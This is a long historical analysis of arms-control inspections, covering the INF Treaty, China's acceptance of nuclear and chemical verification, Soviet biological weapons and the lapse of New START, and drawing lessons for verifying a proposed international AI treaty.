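The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It let both sides keep the nuclear warheads, which crews removed before destroying the missiles. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* describes the verification in detail.

Each side first gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and related equipment, with their locations. The original lists showed what each side had on 1 November 1987, and both governments updated them when the treaty came into force the following summer. In July and August 1988, inspectors visited about 160 sites in the Soviet Union, the United States and seven other countries to check the lists. Their counts broadly matched what the two governments had declared.

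Inspectors then watched crews blow up, burn, crush or cut up the missiles. The Soviet Union got rid of 72 SS-20s by launching them without warheads. By the end of May 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, making 2,692 in all.

For 13 years, each side could also inspect the other's sites at short notice. The yearly quota was 20 inspections for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five, or 185 in total. An American team gave at least 16 hours' notice that it was coming to Moscow or to Ulan-Ude in Siberia, and named the site it wanted to see only after landing, between four and 24 hours later. The Soviet side then had one hour to stop any missiles from leaving the site and nine hours to get the team there. Up to ten inspectors had 24 hours to inspect it. If they wanted a photograph, their Soviet escort had to take it. They could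 record only facts in their report, because the two governments kept the right to decide whether either side had broken the treaty.

These inspections covered only sites that were, or had been, on the agreed lists. An inspector who suspected there was a missile in some other factory or forest had no right to go and look. The challenge inspections in the MIRI draft are meant to fill this gap.

The permanent monitors started work on 2 July 1988. Up to 30 Americans could live beside the Votkinsk missile plant, west of the Urals, and up to 30 Soviet inspectors could live beside a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. According to the Federation of American Scientists, both groups could patrol the perimeter and watch the gates day and night for up to 13 years, but could not enter the plants. They could check any departing vehicle that was large enough to carry a banned missile.

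Votkinsk was difficult to monitor because it still made the SS-25, a legal long-range missile whose second stage differed in length from that of the banned SS-20 by only a few centimetres. The Americans brought in an X-ray scanner called CargoScan to look inside the railcars, and eight times a year they could ask to have a missile canister opened. In March 1989, the Soviet side refused to let them scan three railcars, saying that the two governments had not yet agreed that the machine was ready for use. It had also raised concerns about how the Americans would store the data and whether the X-rays were safe. The US secretary of state complained to his Soviet counterpart, both governments sent experts to the plant, and five days of meetings settled the matter without changing the treaty.

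At Votkinsk, the two missiles were physically different, so an instrument could distinguish them. AI inspectors do not yet have an equally reliable way to tell legal from illegal work on the same chips.

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in July 1991, extended these methods to long-range weapons. It limited those weapons instead of banning them, so inspectors had to count the ones that remained, including the warheads on deployed missiles. START also adopted factory-gate monitoring and allowed inspections at some suspected sites.

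### Why Moscow changed its mind

The Soviet shift toward accepting inspectors began before the Chernobyl accident, though the accident may have sped it up. Akhromeyev's group was drafting its plan a year before the accident, and Gorbachev accepted inspection in principle in January 1986, three months before it. But that offer was easy to make, and all the agreements that actually let inspectors in came after Chernobyl. Gorbachev later wrote that the accident had opened his eyes to what nuclear weapons could do.

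The records of Politburo meetings in 1987 give little support to the idea that Chernobyl helped persuade Soviet leaders to accept inspectors. In February, Gorbachev argued that a separate missile treaty was the only way to get the talks moving. His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, wanted to win back European opinion after the Soviet Union resumed nuclear tests. In April, Gorbachev called his meeting with Shultz "good but empty" and complained that the Americans only wanted concessions, but he still thought a treaty was in the Soviet interest. In July, he defended unequal cuts as a way of clearing Europe of nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive's summaries of these meetings don't mention Chernobyl. But the meetings took place at least ten months after the accident, so it may have influenced decisions in 1986 without coming up again.

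**Economic strain** gave Gorbachev a reason to want an end to the arms race, which he thought was ruining the Soviet economy. But the economy had also been in trouble under earlier leaders, who refused inspection. Inspection itself saved no money, and some of the missiles were expensive to destroy. Economic strain better explains why Gorbachev wanted agreements with Washington than why he accepted inspection, but Washington would not sign without inspection.

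**American pressure** has a similar weakness as an explanation. Nitze credited the treaty to Western strength and unity. The American Pershing II missiles, which arrived in West Germany in late 1983, gave Moscow something to gain from a ban, and Gorbachev called them "a gun pressed to our temple". But Moscow initially responded by walking out of the talks. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought Reagan's belligerence had backfired. In a memorandum of 25 February 1987, Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev based his case for a separate treaty on Reagan's weakness. He argued that scandal had damaged the president and that Moscow would have to make concessions quickly to get any agreement before Reagan left office.

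Scientists helped to end the Soviet linkage of medium-range missiles to Reagan's missile shield, which had held up a missile treaty. The American writer Frances FitzGerald credits a February 1987 speech by the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov with breaking the link. Savranskaya and Blanton find in Gorbachev's internal papers that others, including Yakovlev, mattered more than Sakharov. But they think Velikhov and another Soviet scientist, Roald Sagdeev, helped to persuade Gorbachev that the shield would not work, which gave him less reason to delay the treaty. Soviet and American scientists had been meeting since the 1950s, though, and those meetings had not led earlier Soviet leaders to accept inspectors.

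**A new leader** is the explanation that best fits the timing. The political scientist Archie Brown emphasises Gorbachev's power to appoint people with new ideas, while Janice Gross Stein, also a political scientist, argues that Gorbachev learned from advisers, from foreigners and by trial and error. Gorbachev also overrode his armed forces. When he agreed in April 1987 to scrap a new short-range missile, the Oka, he kept Akhromeyev out of that part of the meeting. The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the concession a "state crime". A month later, a West German amateur pilot flew a light plane through Soviet air defences and landed in central Moscow, which gave Gorbachev an excuse to replace Sokolov. Officers who kept complaining faced threats of party discipline.

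But Gorbachev did not do all of this against the army's wishes. Its planners had understood since the 1970s that a nuclear war in Europe would be unwinnable. Official plans called for Soviet forces to advance 150 kilometres a day, but internal studies found that they could not manage even 50 on a nuclear battlefield, and that most of the soldiers would die of radiation poisoning. The planners could not make this conclusion official policy until a leader was willing to hear it.

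Gorbachev also seems not to have shared Khrushchev's fear that inspectors would reveal Soviet weakness and invite an attack. Anatoly Chernyaev, later his adviser, wrote in his diary on 18 January 1986 that Gorbachev had recognised that "no one will attack us even if we disarm totally". This was Chernyaev's interpretation, and it fits poorly with Gorbachev's remark about a gun to the temple. If it is roughly right, Gorbachev's estimate of the harm from inspection, the s in the earlier inequality, had fallen before Chernobyl could affect his estimate of the danger.

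An AI accident would not necessarily convince Vladimir Putin or Xi Jinping that inspection had fewer drawbacks. Even under Gorbachev, the Soviet Union's new openness was selective, as it was still hiding a large biological weapons programme.

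## How China came to accept nuclear and chemical inspections

When the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in July 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground, the Chinese government called their treaty "a big fraud". It accused the three of protecting a monopoly and proposed abolishing nuclear weapons. In October 1964 China tested its own bomb. It denounced the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 in similar terms, even though that treaty counted China among the five states entitled to keep nuclear weapons.

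By 2002 China had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and several others, and international inspectors were regularly visiting Chinese factories. China's position changed over almost twenty years, one treaty at a time, while Moscow's changed in about three years under one leader.

### What each treaty opened

| Year | Step | What inspectors may see in China | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|---|
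| 1984 | Joins the International Atomic Energy Agency | Nothing, since membership alone brings no inspections | All nuclear sites |
| 1989 | Safeguards agreement takes effect | Civilian nuclear sites that the agency picks from a Chinese list | Weapons sites and anything China leaves off the list |
| 1992 | Joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Nothing new | The same sites as before |
| 1996 | Signs the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Nothing until the treaty takes effect, though China hosts monitoring stations | The Lop Nor test site |
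| 1997 | Ratifies the Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 | Declared chemical plants and, if another member demands it, any other site | Secrets unrelated to chemical weapons |
| 2002 | Additional Protocol takes effect | Mainly Chinese reports on nuclear trade with states that have no nuclear weapons | Weapons sites |

Safeguards are checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires them only of states without nuclear weapons, so China's are voluntary. China gives the International Atomic Energy Agency a list of civilian sites, and the agency chooses a few to inspect. These have included a research reactor and a plant in Shaanxi province that enriches uranium with Russian equipment. China can remove a site from the list, and inspectors do not visit the places where it makes or stores warheads.

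The agency wrote the Additional Protocol in the 1990s, after learning that Iraq had run a secret nuclear programme alongside its declared one. The protocol lets inspectors look for hidden sites in states without nuclear weapons. China's version mostly requires China to report on its nuclear dealings with such states, which helps the agency detect secret programmes in other countries. It gives inspectors little or no new access inside China.

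The chemical convention goes much further. It bans chemical weapons for all members, so China has the same duties as every other member. Members must declare plants that make or use certain chemicals, including commercial plants, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects some of them each year. It has carried out hundreds of inspections in China. Its inspectors also check China's former chemical weapons factories and the chemical shells that the Japanese army abandoned in China in 1945.

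Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site on another member's territory, declared or not, and the host may not refuse. This rule's history resembles that of the 1987 missile treaty. Johnson (2009) recalls in *Unfinished Business*, a history of the test-ban talks, that Washington proposed chemical inspections "anytime, anywhere" in 1984 and retreated after Gorbachev accepted the idea. In July 1991 Washington offered a much weaker procedure, which China, India, Iran and Pakistan cautiously welcomed. The final text was stricter than that offer, but it lets the host manage inspectors' access to protect unrelated secrets.

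The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best Chinese precedent for an AI treaty, because chemical plants, like data centres, are usually businesses that could use their ordinary equipment for something illegal. But no member had requested a challenge inspection by 2025, so nobody knows how China would behave if inspectors arrived at a military base. The US State Department has repeatedly said that it cannot confirm that China's chemical declarations are complete.

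China also gave up little by signing. It said it had already destroyed its small stock of chemical weapons, and the convention obliges Japan to clear up the shells it abandoned in China at its own expense. An AI treaty would require China to limit a technology it is still working hard to develop. Managed access would also be harder to arrange. The chemical convention lets a host cover equipment and log off computers before inspectors enter a room, but inspectors checking a training run would need to examine the computers.

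### Satellites, spies and the test ban

The talks on a complete nuclear test ban ran from January 1994 to September 1996 in Geneva. According to Johnson, who reported on them at the time, China entered the talks without having decided whether to sign a treaty. It had promised in October 1993 to help conclude one by 1996, and it tested a bomb the same day.

China kept testing throughout the test-ban talks. The Acronym Institute, the research group Johnson directed, says this was why Beijing resisted finishing the treaty before 1996. On 11 May 1995, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely, and the nuclear powers promised to show "utmost restraint" in testing. Four days later China exploded a bomb of roughly 100 kilotons. Its generals had planned the test for early May, and diplomats from the other nuclear powers claimed credit for the delay. China held its last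 test on 29 July 1996, announced that it would stop, and signed the test-ban treaty on 24 September.

China objected most strongly to the treaty's approach to inspection. The treaty set up a worldwide network of stations to record tremors, sounds and radioactive particles. The United States wanted states to be able to use their own intelligence, as well as the network's data, when requesting an inspection. China refused to let any national technical means, such as American satellites, trigger one. Its ambassador, Sha Zukang, complained of countries with "a self-assumed mandate as a 'world police'".

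Sha had some reason to be suspicious. In 1993 the United States had accused a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China agreed to a search in a Saudi port, which Sha attended for Beijing, and no such ingredients were found. But his objection also suited China. Only a few governments had good satellites, while everyone would share the network's data, so a ban on national intelligence would have hurt the United States far more than China.

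Russia would accept satellites and seismometers but not intercepted messages or informers, which it called espionage. The Dutch chairman, Jaap Ramaker, adopted a similar position. The treaty lets a state cite information from national technical means if it obtained that information in keeping with international law, a condition that diplomats understood to exclude spying. Sha was still unhappy after the treaty's adoption. CAPSS (2026), an Indian military research centre, lists among his complaints that the text gives national intelligence the same status as the network's data.

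Verifying compliance with an AI treaty would at first depend heavily on spies and whistleblowers. China's record suggests it would resist giving any formal standing to evidence from spies, and perhaps to evidence from whistleblowers too.

### Thirty votes out of 51

The other quarrel was over who could order an inspection. The chemical convention uses a "red light" rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organisation's council vote to stop it. For the test ban, China demanded a "green light" rule, under which no inspection could begin until two-thirds of the council had approved it. Ramaker's draft required a simple majority. Sha said China would not sign on those terms and insisted on settling the matter directly with the Americans. The two countries agreed that an inspection would need 30 of the council's 51 votes, which was the only substantive change to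 the final draft.

| Agreement | Votes China would need to block an inspection of its territory |
|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 31 of 41 members voting against, without China's own vote |
| Test ban, Ramaker's draft | 26 of 51 members withholding support |
| Test ban, as signed | 22 of 51 |
| Test ban, China's first demand | 18 of 51 |
| MIRI's draft AI treaty | China's own vote |

The test-ban figures include China's own vote, so they apply only when China has a seat on the council. Under the chemical convention, neither the country requesting a challenge inspection nor the country facing it may vote on whether to stop the inspection. China feared that the United States and its allies would outvote it. North America and Western Europe have ten seats on the test-ban council and Eastern Europe has seven, so even if all 17 members voted together, they would need 13 more votes to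 approve an inspection.

The veto in the MIRI draft gives China far more than it obtained in Geneva. That should make the draft easier for China to sign but less reassuring to the United States. A voting rule like the one in the test ban treaty would be a plausible compromise, because China has already signed that treaty.

China seems to have made some of its other demands for bargaining. For more than two years it insisted on a right to nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as mining, which almost every other delegation opposed. It gave way in June 1996 in return for a clause that lets a future conference reconsider the question, but only if every member agrees. It also objected to sensors for certain radioactive gases because of their cost, then accepted them at 40 of the network's 80 radioactivity stations.

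In one case, Russia wanted more monitoring near the nuclear test sites, and China objected more strongly than anyone. The United States bypassed the objection by arranging for a planned station in Kazakhstan to move closer to the Chinese border. This brought it nearer to China's test site at Lop Nor and did not require China's permission.

### A signature without ratification

China has never ratified the treaty. Its government says the text is before the legislature, where it has been for more than twenty years. Most outside analysts think China is waiting for the United States, whose Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999. If China ratified alone, it would give up the option of resuming nuclear tests for as long as it remained a member, while the United States, which has conducted more than 1,000 tests to China's 45, would have made no equivalent commitment.

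China loses little by delaying ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, because no country can demand an inspection under the treaty until it takes effect. As China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs explains, that requires ratification by 44 named countries, including India, Pakistan and Israel. China, Russia and Britain had insisted that the treaty bind these three countries. India and Pakistan refused to sign, and both tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

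That has left a serious accusation unresolved. In 2026 American officials said that China had secretly tested a small bomb in 2020, muffling the explosion in an underground cavity. Beijing denied it. New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* finds the American claims "highly credible", partly because this method of concealment is well known. But the existence of a known method shows only that a secret test was possible. Inspectors at Lop Nor might have been able to determine whether one took place, at least if they had arrived soon after the alleged explosion.

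China has cooperated slowly with the monitoring network. During the treaty talks, it wanted the network to exclude very low-frequency sound. In 2013 the CTBTO, the body preparing for the treaty to take effect, reported that a station to detect such sound had been installed at Kunming. The CTBTO's head presented the station's certificate in 2025, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2025), and earthquake stations at Xi'an and Shanghai were starting certification.

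### Why Beijing joined

Some scholars stress China's concern for its reputation. In June 1989 the army killed hundreds of protesters, perhaps more, around Tiananmen Square in Beijing, and Western governments imposed sanctions. Joining treaties was one way to regain respectability. In June 1991 France announced that it would join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left China as the only recognised nuclear power outside it. China announced two months later that it would join too. Japan also penalised China for its nuclear tests by freezing grants in August 1995, though it did not freeze its much larger loans.

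In *Learning versus Adaptation* (1996), the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston judged that Chinese leaders were mostly adjusting their tactics and still saw security as a contest for power. His later book *Social States* (2008) gives more weight to status. He argues that a government that cared only about military power would have rejected the test ban, which froze China's technology well behind America's. In his view, China signed because it did not want other countries, especially developing ones, to see it as obstructing the treaty.

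*China and the CTBT Negotiations* (Zou Yunhua, 1998), published by a research centre at Stanford University, partly supports this. Zou, a Chinese arms-control specialist, says Beijing wanted to keep up with "the trend of the modern world" and needed peaceful surroundings to concentrate on its economy. But a Chinese author writing for Americans two years after China signed the treaty had reason to present the decision favourably. The desire for respectability after 1989 also cannot explain why China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984.

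American pressure better explains the earlier period. When China joined the agency, it was negotiating an agreement to let American companies sell it nuclear reactors. Medeiros (2002) concludes in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* that American rewards and penalties had a "significant and enduring" influence over the following two decades. They worked best on nuclear exports and much less well on missile sales. But Medeiros mainly studies China's sales to countries such as Pakistan and Iran, and a government can stop selling equipment without letting inspectors into its own factories.

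Medeiros also found that many Chinese saw some of these promises as political favours that depended on good relations with Washington. American plans for missile defence, which could weaken China's small nuclear force, made Beijing less cooperative. If China joined an AI treaty to please an American president, it could likewise become less cooperative when relations worsened.

Over the same years China developed a community of officials, scientists and military officers who specialised in arms control, and Medeiros thinks American diplomacy helped to create it. These specialists wrote export rules and carried out China's commitments, and they probably also helped leaders see which inspections were harmless. But the community grew largely because China was joining treaties, so it is hard to treat it as a separate cause of China's acceptance of inspections. A similar community could still matter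 for AI, because a government with nobody who understands how an inspection works has to assume the worst about it.

The explanation that best fits the dates of the test ban is that China had finished the testing it needed. Zou writes that China had "established an effective nuclear force for self-defense". The force was small, with about 80 deployed warheads by Lewis's count in *The Minimum Means of Reprisal* (2004), all on land-based missiles and off alert. Chinese leaders thought this was enough to deter an attack, so more testing was less valuable to them than in the 1960s, and they signed only after completing a last series of tests. In the earlier inequality, g had shrunk, and s was also small because the inspections never reached the warheads.

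China gave up little by joining because it already had a sufficient arsenal, and reputation and American inducements made joining worthwhile. A sufficient level of AI capability is much harder to define. A few dozen missiles that survive an attack can deter a country with thousands, but a second-best AI model may not protect its owner from the best one. If Beijing believes that it has to keep up with the leader, it may never feel safe enough to stop.

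### Whether a shock mattered

No nuclear or chemical disaster prompted China to join these treaties. The closest thing to such a shock was the 1991 Gulf War, in which American forces used precision weapons to defeat Iraq's large army within weeks. This alarmed Chinese generals, who responded by modernising their own forces.

The war did affect inspections indirectly, by changing what other governments demanded. After inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear work, Johnson writes, most states backed wide powers for the new chemical inspectorate, and the same discovery led to the Additional Protocol. China then had to decide whether to join on those terms. An AI accident could affect China in a similar way, even if it did not especially frighten Chinese leaders.

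In May 1998, India and Pakistan, which both border China, tested nuclear weapons. This capability shock did not lead China to ratify the nuclear test ban treaty it had already signed. Ratifying would not have disarmed India, which may be enough to explain why China didn't.

China's record therefore counts against the claim that only a shock can make Beijing accept inspectors. But the inspectors it gradually accepted have never had access to its nuclear weapons.

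### The nuclear limits China still refuses

The United States has wanted China to join a three-way nuclear agreement with Russia since Donald Trump's first term. China says its arsenal is too small. In July 2020 the Chinese diplomat Fu Cong said that China would be happy to join the next day if the United States reduced its arsenal to the size of China's, and added that he knew this would not happen.

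China is expanding its nuclear arsenal, but it is still far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair* gives Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that, in January 2026, China had about 620 warheads, the United States 5,042 and Russia 5,420.

Equal limits would not force China to cut anything now. New START, the American–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* reports Lewis's view that China would be unlikely to exceed 700 even if it loaded every launcher it has. So China probably has another objection. It may want to keep the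 freedom to build more, or it may fear the inspections. A country with few missiles relies on its enemies not knowing where they all are, and a list of sites to inspect would reveal that.

China held a round of arms-control talks with the United States in November 2023 but suspended them in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. Nothing in the talks themselves caused the break, which fits Medeiros's findings about the 1990s. If Beijing treated AI inspections the same way, it could halt them over a dispute about Taiwan.

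Trump tried again in 2026, and China's replies were mixed. On 15 October, Sputnik reported, China's embassy in Washington said that arms-control consultations were possible if the United States created the conditions for them, above all by respecting China's key interests. The next day, according to Sputnik, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that asking China to join disarmament negotiations at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and impossible. After the two countries' foreign ministers spoke by phone in November, Washington announced that they had discussed nuclear disarmament. China did not mention this in its account of the call, the Bulgarian news site Vesti noted.

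On 19 November Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". The Egyptian news site El Balad points out that their statement included no timetable for binding talks on cuts. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests they start by promising to warn one another before missile launches. China already has such an agreement with Russia, and it voluntarily told the United States about two missile tests in the Pacific, in 2024 and 2026.

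*US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that the Trump administration is also pushing for something closer to inspection, with each country letting the other visit some of its nuclear sites. If China agrees, it will presumably choose what the visitors see, as it does with its list of civilian reactors.

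## Treaties broken or abandoned, from biological weapons to New START

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where Moscow could veto any action against itself.

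### Biopreparat

In the early 1970s, Soviet leaders set up an organisation called Biopreparat. It secretly developed biological weapons, and its work on vaccines and other medicines explained why it needed fermenters and secure laboratories. The programme, including the army's laboratories, employed about 60,000 people at its peak in the 1980s. They worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could reportedly have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in about seven months of wartime production.

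Many Soviet officials seem to have believed that the Americans were cheating too. They suspected that President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 was a trick. Mutual inspections might have corrected this mistake. In December 1991 Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, toured former weapons sites in the United States. He later wrote that the visit convinced him the American programme had ended, but that his superiors still wanted a report that it was continuing.

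On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from an army plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. US officials voiced suspicions in 1980, but some American scientists found the meat story plausible. One of them, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, later led a team that found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip, about four kilometres long, downwind of the plant on the day of the leak.

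The accident was a harmful shock on Soviet soil, and it made Moscow more secretive. The government hid the cause for 13 years and built up anthrax production at Stepnogorsk. It could hide the cause because the spores killed people and animals only within about 50 kilometres, whereas radiation from Chernobyl reached Sweden. Leaders could also hide an AI accident if the damage stayed inside their country and they controlled the evidence.

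Western governments learned the scale of the programme from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in October 1989, 17 years after Moscow signed the convention. In January 1991, British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites. They saw equipment that made little sense for civilian work, including chambers for testing clouds of germs, but their hosts denied any weapons work. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992 and gave a fuller account.

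Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. That September, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit each other's civilian biological sites, with military sites to follow. The civilian visits took place in 1993 and 1994. Russian visitors then claimed to have found suspicious features at an American drug company's plant. The Russian army would not open its laboratories despite Yeltsin's admission, and the talks petered out by about 1996. Russia's main military biological laboratories remain closed to foreign inspectors.

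### The protocol of 2001

The convention's members began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. By spring 2001, the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a draft of about 200 pages. The draft would have required governments to declare their biodefence laboratories, vaccine plants and certain other sites. Inspectors would have visited some of these at random and could have investigated suspected violations anywhere.

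On 25 July 2001, American negotiator Donald Mahley rejected the draft verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention and said that no rewriting could fix it. He argued that it would not detect or deter cheating, and that it would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. Drug companies had similar worries. An inspector who took a few cells of a valuable strain could have enabled a competitor to make the product, much as a copy of an AI model's internal parameters lets someone else run the model.

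The objection about detection had some substance. A vaccine plant can switch to making a weapon and back, and its staff can sterilise the equipment before inspectors arrive. Shortly before the rejection, the Pentagon had secretly built a small germ plant in Nevada from equipment anyone could buy, to see how easily a terrorist group or hostile state could do the same. The plant reportedly cost less than $2 million and made harmless relatives of anthrax. The project supported Mahley's argument, but Washington would also have had trouble explaining it to inspectors.

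Supporters of the protocol replied that they had never expected to catch everything. They argued that declarations and visits would have forced a cheating state to maintain a cover story at every site, which would have been difficult for a programme as large as the Soviet one, with its 60,000 staff. They were probably right about a programme of that size, though the visits of 1991 suggest that a determined host could have kept denying what inspectors saw.

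A few weeks after the rejection, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI later concluded that an American army scientist had sent the letters. Americans had become more afraid of biological weapons, but the administration still did not believe that the protocol, with its inspections, would reduce the danger. In December it proposed ending the negotiations. China and Russia also had objections to the draft, but because the United States had refused it, they did not have to say whether they would sign.

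### How far AI resembles biology

Biological weapons and AI both depend on equipment with ordinary civilian uses, in buildings that look like many others. But training a forbidden AI model takes much more equipment than making a biological weapon, even at the low limit in the MIRI draft, and inspectors could track the chips from the few factories that make them. They couldn't track fermenters this way, since breweries and dairies use them too.

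AI resembles biological weapons more closely once a model exists, because an engineer can copy the model onto a portable drive, much as a weapons scientist can regrow a stockpile from one vial. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at eight bits each. Sixteen H100s can run it, since they have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, and the MIRI draft requires registration only for more than 16. Inspectors who missed the training of a similar model would therefore have little chance of finding a copy later.

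AI research is also more like biology than missile-building, because useful experiments can run on a few chips. A cap on very large training runs should be easier to verify than the Biological Weapons Convention, but a ban on research might not be.

### How the US–Russian treaties ended

The treaties that Washington and Moscow signed from 1987 onwards had the verification that the biological convention lacked. Most of them have now ended.

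| Treaty | What happened | Washington's reasons | Moscow's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF | The United States left in August 2019 | Russia had deployed a banned missile, and China faced no limits | The missile was legal, and American launchers in Romania and Poland could fire banned ones |
| Open Skies | The United States left in November 2020 and Russia in December 2021 | Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia | America's allies would not promise to keep their photographs from Washington |
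| Test ban | Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023 | The United States signed in 1996 but has never ratified | Russia wanted the same legal position as the United States |
| New START | Russia suspended it in February 2023, and it expired in February 2026 | Russia had violated it, and it left out China and Russia's shorter-range weapons | Washington sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine, and Britain and France faced no limits |

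The INF Treaty dispute was about a Russian cruise missile called the 9M729. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014, and Moscow at first denied that the missile existed. In 2017, after Washington named it, Moscow acknowledged the missile but later said its range was 480 kilometres, just short of the 500 at which the ban began.

According to American intelligence, Russia first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well beyond 500 kilometres, which the INF Treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then tested the same missile over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Each test could pass as legal on its own, and analysts identified the violation only by considering them together. NATO governments accepted the American finding, but Washington kept much of its evidence secret. In January 2019 the Russian army showed foreign officers a launcher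 and a missile canister. The Americans did not attend because seeing the canister would not have allowed them to judge the missile's range.

The treaty's inspections had ended on schedule in 2001, so inspectors had no right to examine the 9M729 missile. In October 2020, after the treaty had ended, Putin offered mutual checks at the American launcher sites in Europe and at Russian bases in Kaliningrad. NATO did not take up the offer, which came after Russia had deployed the missile elsewhere. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia was firing 9M729s at his country, and a Ukrainian military source said that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres.

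The Open Skies Treaty, in force from 2002, let about 30 countries fly over each other's territory and take photographs, much as Eisenhower had proposed in 1955. The United States has excellent satellites, so it lost little by leaving. Its European allies lost more, because many had relied on the flights for pictures of Russia.

### New START, from a pause to a lapse

New START took effect in 2011 and limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. It was the first treaty that let inspectors directly count the warheads on a missile (Liang and Kimball, 2026, *New START on the Brink*). The two sides had carried out 328 inspections by March 2020, when they agreed to stop because of COVID-19. The inspections never resumed. In August 2022 Russia formally closed its sites to inspectors, saying that Western sanctions prevented its own inspectors from travelling to the United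 States.

In January 2023 the US State Department declared for the first time that Russia was violating New START, because Russia had refused to admit inspectors. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the department still thought Russia had probably been below the treaty's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads at the end of 2022.

Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START on 21 February 2023. Daily Maverick (2023) quotes him saying that the West wanted to "inflict a strategic defeat on us and crawl into our nuclear facilities". Meduza's *Mr Putin, the mic is yours* (2023) reports that he also called it nonsense to admit American inspectors while Washington was helping Ukraine attack Russian aircraft. Two months earlier, Ukrainian drones had struck Engels, a base for Russia's nuclear bombers. A government would have good reason to hesitate before letting its enemy's main arms supplier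 inspect such a base.

Putin probably had another motive too, since Russia had closed its sites months before the strike on Engels. Liang and Kimball report that his conditions for resuming were an end to American support for Ukraine and the inclusion of Britain and France in arms control talks. Neither condition would have made an inspection less revealing, so he seems to have also been using inspections as leverage.

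Russia said it would keep to New START's numerical limits. It kept announcing missile launches but stopped the twice-yearly exchange of data and most other notifications, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*. The United States responded by withholding its own data. By January 2025, the U.S. State Department (2025) could no longer give totals for Russia's forces or certify its compliance. The department thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during 2024, but had "high confidence" that there had been no large-scale violation.

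Five extra warheads would have put Russia 0.3 per cent over New START's limit, which would hardly have affected the nuclear balance. An AI treaty has less room for error, because one illegal training run might produce the system that the treaty was meant to prevent. In *Next Steps in Arms Control?*, Dodge (2025) thinks that even New START could not be saved, and that America would have done better to help defeat Russia in Ukraine than to prioritise a failed agreement.

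In September 2025, with five months left on New START, Putin offered to observe its numerical limits for another year if Washington did the same. His offer did not include verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. President Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea, but he never took it up. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, he called it a "bad deal". His under secretary of state for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, said an extension would not have benefited the United States, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, later blamed the lack of an extension on an American wish to build up quickly, in an interview for Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026).

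Putin's offer resembles the bargain of 1963, when Moscow accepted a partial test ban without inspectors. Russia gave up little by making the offer, because the United States had many spare warheads that it could load onto existing missiles if the limits lapsed. But the offer suggests that in 2025 Moscow objected less to limits than to foreigners checking them, and Moscow might take the same view of AI.

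### What has replaced it

No treaty now limits the number of American or Russian nuclear weapons, and neither country inspects the other's. The two governments still warn each other of missile launches and keep crisis centres open day and night. The European Council on Foreign Relations says that on 11 September 2001 these centres helped to reassure the Kremlin that American forces on alert were not preparing to attack Russia. On the day New START expired, Washington and Moscow agreed to restore high-level military contacts, which had lapsed in 2021. These channels help the two sides avoid misunderstandings, but they don't let either side check the size of the other's arsenal.

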